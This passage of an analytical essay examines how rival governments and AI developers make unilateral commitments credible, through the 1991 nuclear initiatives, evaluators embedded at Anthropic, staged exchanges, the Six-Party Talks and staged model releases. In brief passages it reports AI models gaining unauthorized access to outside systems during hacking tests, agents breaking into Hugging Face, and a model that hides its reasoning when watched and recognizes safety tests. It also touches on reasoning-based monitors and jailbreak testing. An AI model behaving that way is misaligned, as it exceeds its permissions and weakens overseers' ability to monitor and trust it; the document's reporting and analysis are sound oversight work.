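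On 27 September, Bush had an American diplomat brief Gorbachev, telephoned him, and then announced the cuts on television. Gorbachev telephoned Bush on 5 October before announcing his own.

| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines; put air-defence warheads in storage and eliminate some |
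| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many and store the rest | Remove them from surface ships and multipurpose submarines; store them and eliminate some |
| Long-range bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range land-based missiles | Take those due for elimination under START off alert; end two mobile missile programmes | Take 503 off alert, 134 of them with multiple warheads; stop developing a small mobile missile; cap rail-mobile launchers |

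Gorbachev also promised to retire three more missile submarines with 48 launchers, cut long-range weapons below the START limits and stop nuclear testing for a year. Bush had asked him to stop developing land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but he did not promise to do so. He offered further steps if the United States did the same, such as eliminating all tactical naval weapons and storing the nuclear weapons of tactical aircraft units. The United States kept nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, so the offer on aircraft never took effect.

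Many senior Soviet officials doubted that the American proposal was genuine. Money may have helped persuade them, since an official in Moscow estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Both presidents therefore had reasons to make cuts whether or not the other was acting in good faith.

The Soviet Union broke up in December. On 28 January 1992 Bush announced a second round, which included stopping production of the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, replied the next day, confirming Gorbachev's promises and making some more definite. Russia would eliminate a third of its tactical warheads for use at sea, half of those for air defence and half of those for tactical aircraft.

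Both sides carried out the withdrawals quickly. By May 1992 Russia had brought home the tactical warheads stationed in other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush announced that the United States had finished withdrawing its ground-launched and naval weapons. The number of warheads Russia then destroyed is much less certain, because no outsider counted the ones in storage or watched the dismantling.

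*Lopsided Arms Control* (Gottemoeller, 2000) describes another difficulty. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American official responsible for nonproliferation, had talked in Moscow with an acquaintance from the Russian navy. He told her that the navy had taken the warheads off its ships but still required the ships to be "nuclear-ready", and still judged captains by how well their sailors trained to handle nuclear weapons. She replied that the United States had dropped such training. He didn't believe her, even after she explained that it saved money, because he couldn't see why any navy would change its procedures without a formal agreement.

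This is one officer's account, but it shows why facts would not have settled the matter. An inspector who boarded a Russian ship and found no warheads would have reported that Russia had kept its word. Gottemoeller thought Washington had also wanted the ships to lose their ability to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments had never agreed on what counted as carrying out the initiatives. The officer's disbelief also shows that the lack of checks hurt the United States, which had done more than it promised and got no credit for it, at least from him.

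The dispute never ended, and in 2018 the Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* listed the 1991 initiatives among the commitments Russia was violating. Without agreed standards or inspections, neither government could prove its case to the other.

Gottemoeller didn't want to give up unilateral measures, which she considered a proven way to speed up stalled arms control. She suggested broad common guidelines, such as storing warheads away from areas where forces are deployed, and reciprocal visits to ships. Governments could also start with unilateral cuts and add monitoring later. The guidelines would have made the facts outsiders gathered more useful, even without any right to inspect.

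### Showing compliance without a treaty

A maker can also produce its own evidence. Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig call this demonstrative verification in *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025). Treaty partners negotiate in advance what inspectors may see, but a party using demonstrative verification can show others that it has taken a step without its rival's agreement. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to demonstrate publicly that they have carried out a unilateral step, whether or not anyone reciprocates or believes them.

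*Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) gives the example of a government that announces it has taken 50 warheads off missiles it expects to scrap and plans to remove more. It does the work where the other side's satellites can see it and invites that side to take a similar step. The other side gets evidence without sending inspectors, and the first government reveals nothing about how its warheads are built.

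Satellites might show crews opening silos and trucks driving away, but they would have trouble showing that the warheads never came back. Demonstration works best for acts that leave visible, lasting traces, such as cutting up a bomber, and works poorly for showing that something is absent, as the Russian navy would have had to do.

Checks are also more convincing when the inspectors choose where to look. Suppose a government has 20 storage sites and has hidden warheads in four of them. If the government picks five sites to open, it can pick ones without warheads. If the inspectors pick five at random, they have a 72 percent chance of opening at least one of the four. An AI maker that wants to be believed should therefore let inspectors choose where to look, even if it limits how much they see there.

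### Evaluators inside Anthropic

When an AI company reports on the safety of its own models, it chooses which evidence to include. The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September 2026 should reduce that control over the evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

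Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that Anthropic generally tries to share such details when enough is at stake.

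METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights under a three-tier system that Anthropic is still developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
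|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute publicly | None announced in October |
| Highest | Much like an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators, but its arrangements are less clear. Reuters reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible in its talks, according to a person familiar with them. Until OpenAI's terms are public, a rival should not assume that OpenAI's evaluators can publish bad news.

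Even limited outside access can turn up facts that a company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic found that incident itself, but it might not have looked there if it had not been preparing material for METR.

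Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners away, and the regulator can order it to change its conduct. METR supplies facts and opinions, but Anthropic still decides whether a threshold has been crossed and whether to stop a training run.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

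METR was reviewing Anthropic's arguments about risk long before its staff began working inside the company. The first review, in October 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low. In May, however, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", ITmedia reported. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, published on 20 October, was that Anthropic was right. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

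Those grounds matter to anyone relying on the conclusion, because limited capabilities are reassuring only until the next model arrives, while good safeguards might keep working. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

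Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the new terms, so they lacked the access that the embedded team now has and could not go through the company's records themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor edits in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

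Two METR publications followed on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

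Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Five days after the assessment was published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. METR may not have caused the announcement, since Anthropic was already preparing its own report on where it stood. But after the assessment, Anthropic would have found it awkward to tell investors that nothing had changed.

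Outsiders still can't check much of METR's reasoning and have to take it on trust. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat, but argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration could show others how to go faster.

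### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators".

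An auditor may check only whether a company follows its own procedures, whereas METR checks whether the company's conclusions about risk are right. A company with a weak policy could therefore pass an audit by following it. Minimum standards for internal controls are also not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

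Because the Accord is voluntary, the promise to bring in an outside check is a non-binding commitment. A company could later dismiss an auditor it hired, although it would have to explain why. Amodei wants legislation to require auditing and embedded evaluators, which would make it much harder for a company to dismiss an auditor it disliked.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and sometimes pay them. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. There was no settled funding system, and no standard for what embedded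 evaluators should see or how they should report.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

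An AI evaluator's opinion is harder to check than a pollution reading, so repeat measurements would help less. A nonprofit that takes no money from the company may also hesitate to offend it, because the nonprofit can't do its work unless the company gives it access.

Such pressure reduces the value of good news more than that of bad news. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30 percent chance that a company has crossed a threshold, and an independent reviewer is right 90 percent of the time. If the reviewer reports "not crossed", the chance falls to about 5 percent. Now suppose the reviewer depends on the company and suppresses half of its unwelcome findings, reporting them as "not crossed". The same report then lowers the chance only to 20 percent. But if either reviewer reports that the company has crossed the threshold, the chance rises to 79 percent, because nobody pressed the dependent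 reviewer to report a crossing.

Anthropic's veto therefore barely changes how much weight METR's October criticisms deserve. It somewhat reduces the weight that METR's agreement that the risk was low deserves, though a reviewer willing to publish such criticisms was probably not suppressing half of its bad news.

### Facts about rivals

An evaluator inside Anthropic can help a competitor decide whether to believe Anthropic's promises, but it can't tell Anthropic whether its competitors have met the conditions that some of those promises depend on.

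Released models are a poor guide to rivals' capabilities, because companies use stronger ones internally. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that the recent acceleration in AI progress shows up only when one includes these unreleased models. A company that judged its lead by its rivals' public products could easily overestimate it.

Outsiders can see new data centres and their cooling equipment in satellite images, and can roughly estimate from permits and power contracts how much computing power a developer will have. None of these sources shows what the chips are doing. A company that paused a training run could use the same chips to serve customers, and the data centre would look the same from above. A rival could also hide a large run among ordinary work or split it between sites, and the small experiments that make training more efficient would be even harder to spot.

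Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights of the model they were training. The developer would later describe its training runs to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of the training to check that description against samples of the saved records. Governments would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could train a model on a secret stock. This could provide strong evidence that a developer had kept to a limit, but it would require a reliable register of chips and the developer's cooperation, so a company could not use it to monitor an unwilling rival.

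A reviewer with access to several companies could fill part of the gap. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In principle, such a reviewer could tell each company whether the others had met a stated condition without revealing how the others trained their models. But all the relevant companies would have to take part, including the Chinese developers, who were not included in METR's assessment.

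Anthropic's present terms also make it harder for one reviewer to compare several companies. Clubic reported that the embedded METR team can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. That separation makes it safer for Anthropic to open its systems, but a reviewer comparing companies would need their permission to pass at least a yes-or-no answer from one to another.

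## Dividing the commitment into stages

An outside reviewer can often confirm only part of what a maker has done. The two sides can still limit how much they risk on any one judgement by splitting a large exchange into small ones. The economist Thomas Schelling argued for this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Whoever pays second may be tempted to keep the money, and the other can anticipate this, so neither pays. If they divide the million into many small gifts, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one gift at a time. The gifts still to come also give both a reason to continue.

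### Ten steps of 1 instead of one step of 10

Suppose each of two governments can make a concession that would lose it 10 and gain the other 20. If both deliver, each gains 10. If only one delivers, it loses 10 and the other gains 20. A government therefore does 10 better by cheating, and it has no later exchange to lose.

The governments could instead make ten exchanges. In each exchange, each side gives up 1 and receives something worth 2. Both move at the same time, and if one side cheats, the other stops for good. Cheating in any exchange now saves only 1, and the cheater loses a gain of 1 on every exchange that remains.

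| Where one side cheats | Saved by cheating | Later gains lost | Cheat's total | Honest side's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchange | 10 | 0 | 20 | −10 |
| Step 1 of 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 | −1 |
| Step 5 of 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Step 9 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Step 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 8 |

If both sides are honest throughout, each ends with 10. A side that cheats before step 9 ends with less, and one that cheats at step 9 ends no better off, so cheating is tempting only at the last step. Dividing the commitment also cuts the most an honest side can lose from 10 to 1.

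But if both sides know that step 10 is the last, both will cheat there. Since neither expects the other to cooperate at step 10, neither has anything to lose by cheating at step 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Taken strictly, this means that ten steps are no better than one.

People don't usually behave that strictly. In an experiment that Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, students played 25 series of ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. With some experience, they typically cooperated for most of a series and cheated near the end, but they started cheating earlier as they learned. David Kreps and three colleagues had shown in 1982 that even a small chance that the other player simply responds in kind can make it worth cooperating until late in the game.

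It also helps if the parties don't know which step will be the last. If each step is followed by another with probability p, the expected gain from future steps is p/(1 − p). When p is at least one half, this is at least 1, the amount saved by cheating.

The parties can also make each step smaller than the last. Suppose the first exchange is worth 5 to each side and each later exchange is worth half the one before, so that the tenth is worth about 0.01. At every step, cheating then saves only about 0.01 more than the remaining steps are worth, and a slight concern for reputation would outweigh that. But an honest side risks losing 5 at the start. In Osgood's GRIT, the steps instead start small and grow.

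Adding stages also gives the parties more occasions for honest disputes. If each of ten stages has a 5 percent chance of ending in a disagreement that stops the process, the parties have about a 60 percent chance of finishing.

### Steps that one side can take back

All this assumes that neither side can take back what it has given. Suppose one government dismantles a tenth of its nuclear plants at each step, while the other lifts a tenth of its sanctions. The second government can comply for all ten steps and then reimpose every sanction at once. Apart from whatever the first government gained in the meantime, it has lost 10 and the second has gained 20, as if they had made a single exchange and the second had cheated.

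If both governments can undo their steps, neither gains much by reversing course, because each can expect the other to do the same. But neither obtains anything lasting. The safest arrangement is to pair steps that are about equally hard to undo, which is difficult when one side offers to destroy something and the other offers to change a policy.

### The Six-Party Talks

China, Japan, North Korea, Russia, South Korea and the United States began talks on North Korea's nuclear programme in 2003. In a joint statement of 19 September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. The other five offered energy aid, security assurances and better relations. The six governments agreed to proceed in phases, on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action".

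The parties did not agree on which step would follow which. North Korea wanted a light-water reactor, a type of nuclear power plant that is less convenient for making weapons material, and the others had agreed to discuss one "at an appropriate time". The day after the joint statement, North Korea said it would not give up its weapons until it had the reactor. The United States held that the appropriate time would come after North Korea had disarmed.

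A separate dispute then delayed the talks. It concerned about $25 million of North Korean money, frozen in a Macau bank after the US Treasury accused the bank of money laundering. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The following year the six governments agreed on more specific steps.

| Stage | North Korea | The other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Initial actions, agreed in February 2007 | Shut down and seal the Yongbyon nuclear complex; readmit IAEA inspectors | Send 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil; the United States starts the process of removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism |
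| Second phase, detailed in October 2007 | Disable three main plants at Yongbyon and declare all nuclear programmes by 31 December | Bring total aid to the equivalent of 1 million tons of oil; the United States lifts the terrorism listing and some trade restrictions in parallel with North Korea's actions |
| Later phase | Abandon its weapons and programmes | Left for later negotiation |

The initial actions went fairly well once North Korea had its money back. It shut down Yongbyon in July 2007, three months late, which the IAEA confirmed. In the second phase, it was supposed to disable the plants so that they would be hard to restart, but not destroy them. By the summer of 2008 it had completed eight of eleven disabling measures, but it had slowed the removal of the reactor's fuel rods, complaining that the oil was arriving late.

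North Korea also gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records. It handed over its declaration on 26 June, six months after the deadline, and blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next day. The declaration covered plutonium. The two governments had set aside American suspicions about uranium enrichment and nuclear help to Syria for a separate, confidential exchange. On the day of the declaration, President George W. Bush lifted the trade restrictions and told Congress he intended to remove North Korea from the terrorism list, which the law allowed him to do after 45 days.

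The 45 days passed in August and North Korea was still on the list. Before removing it, Washington wanted an agreement on how to verify the declaration, including the right to take samples that could show how much plutonium North Korea had made. The October 2007 agreement required a "complete and correct" declaration but did not mention verification. North Korea argued that it had delivered the declaration and that verification belonged to the later phase. Washington argued that nobody could call a declaration complete and correct without checking it. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had acknowledged in June that the United States was moving verification forward from the third phase to the second.

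Both governments could therefore say that the other had to move next. North Korea stopped disabling its plants in August, and in September it barred inspectors from the reprocessing plant where it extracted plutonium. Bush took North Korea off the terrorism list on 11 October, after an American envoy returned from Pyongyang with what Washington described as a verification agreement that included sampling. A month later North Korea said it had agreed only to site visits, document checks and interviews. Talks in December did not settle the dispute. By then or soon afterwards, the other governments had supplied roughly three-quarters of the promised aid, and Washington said there would be no more oil without a verification agreement. North Korea quit the talks in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned its launch of a long-range rocket, and tested another nuclear device in May.

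A better boundary between the stages might not have saved the deal. North Korea had received benefits for giving up the use of an ageing reactor, while the largest step, giving up its bombs, still lay ahead. It may never have intended to take that step, and sampling might have exposed a false declaration. But because the boundary was vague, even a sincere North Korea could have stopped where it did and claimed to be following "action for action". A drafter can reduce this danger by specifying the act that completes each stage, who confirms it, and whether confirmation comes before or after the other side's next step.

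Both sides later reversed some of their concessions. North Korea restarted the Yongbyon reactor in 2013 without rebuilding its cooling tower, and the United States put the country back on the terrorism list in 2017. The other governments could not recover the oil they had supplied.

### Releasing AI models in stages

AI developers release models in stages to learn how people misuse them before too many people have them. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model. In February it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had not specified beforehand how much misuse would make it stop. Since OpenAI could not recall weights it had published, it made sense to start with the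 weakest version. But in August two researchers published their own model of about the same size as the full GPT-2, so by November withholding the full model was less useful.

Anthropic used a more reversible method for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It kept the weights on servers it controlled and restricted who could use the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws that the makers of major operating systems and web browsers didn't know about. Anthropic had let its own staff use an early version widely from 24 February, after spending 24 hours checking that it was unlikely to damage internal systems. On 7 April it announced that it would not make the model generally available.

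About 50 organizations got access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. A group on the chat service Discord may have gained unauthorized access on the first day, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

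Anthropic had made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic would both build the safeguards and decide whether they were sufficient. A footnote in the system card notes that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to hold the model back. Anthropic was therefore more careful than it had promised to be, but this also meant the policy had no test for ending the restriction.

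On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, provided each met its security requirements. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which it had not yet developed and did not know of any other developer having developed. It expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without such safeguards. If so, restricting its own model would be useful for only a limited time.

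A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had the same weights as Mythos 5, a new restricted model, but added filters that detected requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Their *System Card* (2026) concluded that breaking the hacking safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Anthropic said that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards (Quartz, 2026).

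Safeguards that nobody had developed on 2 June were ready on 9 June, which is odd. Anthropic may have meant something more ambitious in its first statement, where it wrote that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, so that they would stop attackers without hindering defenders. Fable 5's filters were strong but not precise. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model. The filters left ordinary users with about the same hacking ability as before. Anthropic could fairly say that it had built sufficient safeguards for the product it released, but an outsider who read the 2 June statement would have expected a longer wait.

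On 12 June the US government overruled Anthropic's judgement by barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't comply without disabling both models for all customers. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it reported that the government's letter gave no details but that officials seemed to know of a way to bypass the model's protections. On 30 June the company announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored global access to Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the intervening two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Neither side had said publicly beforehand what would end the suspension.

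Because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers, it could withdraw a public model three days after releasing it, though it could not take back whatever users had already learned. The full hacking abilities remain restricted, but far more people can now request access to them. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic invites security teams and life scientists to apply through verification programmes.

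Amodei later cited the restriction as evidence that Anthropic puts safety ahead of speed. In October he said the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, so he was presumably counting from February, when staff began using the model.

### OpenAI's paused training run

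A developer can also divide training into stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its safety policy. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and had not started it when it published the post.

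OpenAI would first train and test on a smaller scale to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This sequence is sensible because a small run gives a bad model less opportunity to do damage. But OpenAI gave no number or date and named no outside judge. Almost any favourable result would count as more evidence, so an outsider could not show that the company had resumed too early.

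Its rules for smaller decisions were much tighter. Some research involving Astra would stay paused until OpenAI had moved it to computing systems that met stricter security requirements, which an inspector could check. An automated monitor would watch training for signs of problems such as unauthorized access, and OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. Doubt was therefore enough reason to pause, as it was enough reason for Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

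The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is trying to do. 80,000 Hours reported that Astra wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, and recognized about half of its safety tests as tests. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. That decision concerned a release rather than the large training run, but it suggests how OpenAI might judge "more evidence of alignment" when the evidence is unclear.

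### Amodei's outline of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation on frontier AI and described steps Anthropic had taken towards them on its own. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block them. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as METR now does at Anthropic. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Under the last principle, the law would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

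His essay mixes what Anthropic has done with what it intends to do and what it wants Congress to require of everyone. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of the company's own measures.

| Measure | Status on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Done, with limits on what they can see |
| Secure computing clusters for the most sensitive models; repair of more than 18,000 security issues | Done, according to Amodei |
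| Start of the next model's training moved from November to January | In effect |
| General release of some new advanced models postponed | In effect |
| Transfer of more than 100 further employees to safety and security work | Under way |
| Longer training delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January | Promised; Anthropic judges |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve future ones | Promised as an experiment |
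| Wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers | Depends on Congress |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block training and release | Depends on Congress |
| Coordination with China on AI safety | Depends on both governments |

Outsiders can't measure some of the steps Anthropic has taken on its own. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported that the postponed models had not met the standards Anthropic thought necessary, but a rival doesn't know which models these are or what would satisfy the company. Smaller research projects also continued during the training delay.

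Amodei called the postponed launches "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he published the essay. One day's trading is poor evidence of their reaction, especially since the company had already disclosed a training delay in October. But if shareholders did welcome the delays, the delays are a weaker signal of restraint than they would be if shareholders had objected.

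The 14-day wait is the clearest example of a small step. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presents it as a beginning, and Mathur adds that Anthropic could extend it over time. Amodei has not said what would trigger an extension. The philosopher asked whether two weeks is worth anything, and this can be estimated. Older models can keep doing research during the wait, so Anthropic loses only the extra speed of the new model. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic loses less than five days of work at the new speed from a 14-day wait and 20 days from a 60-day wait. If it makes research five times as fast, the losses are about 11 and 48 days. The wait therefore slows a company most when its models are improving fastest, much like the reactor control rod Amodei compares it to.

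Häggström (2026) found the offer hopelessly small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would be enough to put AI beyond Anthropic's control, and calculated that six waits of 14 days would gain humanity 84 days at most. His main objection was that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt them alone. Amodei's reason is that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so waiting two or three months after each model could use up Anthropic's whole lead. This doesn't explain why the company chose 14 days instead of, say, 30.

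It is also unclear exactly what the wait covers. It applies to models that advance the frontier and to research aimed at improving capabilities, but not to safety and security work once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use. A new model that checks training software for security flaws might also make the software run faster. Anthropic will have to decide whether that counts as security work or capabilities research, and the Six-Party Talks showed that parties can argue for a long time over such classifications. Embedded evaluators could at least report how the company makes them.

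Mowshowitz supported the five principles but worried that a company could satisfy a law requiring risk assessments and audits without becoming much safer. He also wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Including those states would remove that objection, but Amodei also argues that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Without an answer, a government considering a joint pause can't tell whether Anthropic would support it.

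## Changing or withdrawing the commitment

Dividing a commitment into stages limits what either side can lose at one step, but the party that made it can still abandon it entirely. The Soviet Union did this in 1961, when it ended its suspension of nuclear tests. Anthropic gave up its best-known safety pledge in February 2026.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each made their own declaration on stopping nuclear tests, rather than signing an agreement. The Soviet Union announced in March that it had stopped, and called on the other two to do the same. They continued testing, as the Soviet Union complained in a statement to the United Nations later that year.

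On 22 August, after Western and Soviet experts in Geneva had concluded that inspectors could police a test ban, President Dwight Eisenhower (1958) promised in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. If the negotiations led to an agreement, he would extend the suspension a year at a time, but only if an inspection system was working and the two sides were making satisfactory progress on other arms control.

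The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn, and Moscow radio claimed that the country had been "forced to resume", according to Time's *The Atom*. The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October, when the talks opened, but Soviet tests went on into November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer. But he continued the suspension "for the time being", and the Soviet tests soon stopped. If he had insisted on his condition in the first week, there would probably have been no moratorium.

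In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their suspensions of nuclear testing to the end of the year. *Atom Tests* (The Press, 1959) reported that the Soviet government then promised not to test unless "the Western Powers" did. *Time* pointed out that this left the United States to choose between the propaganda loss of testing first and continuing the suspension.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* records American officials discussing this difficulty that December. Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested announcing that the United States had no present intention of testing but reserved the right to, while privately renewing the suspension week by week. Vice President Richard Nixon feared that negotiations and other world events would turn this into an indefinite moratorium. Defence Secretary Thomas Gates pointed out that there might always be a summit,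 foreign visit or election that gave the government a reason not to announce a resumption. Others worried that the weapons laboratories would decline, and that the country would end up with a test ban without inspections. The CIA director, asked about secret Soviet underground tests, said there was no evidence of any.

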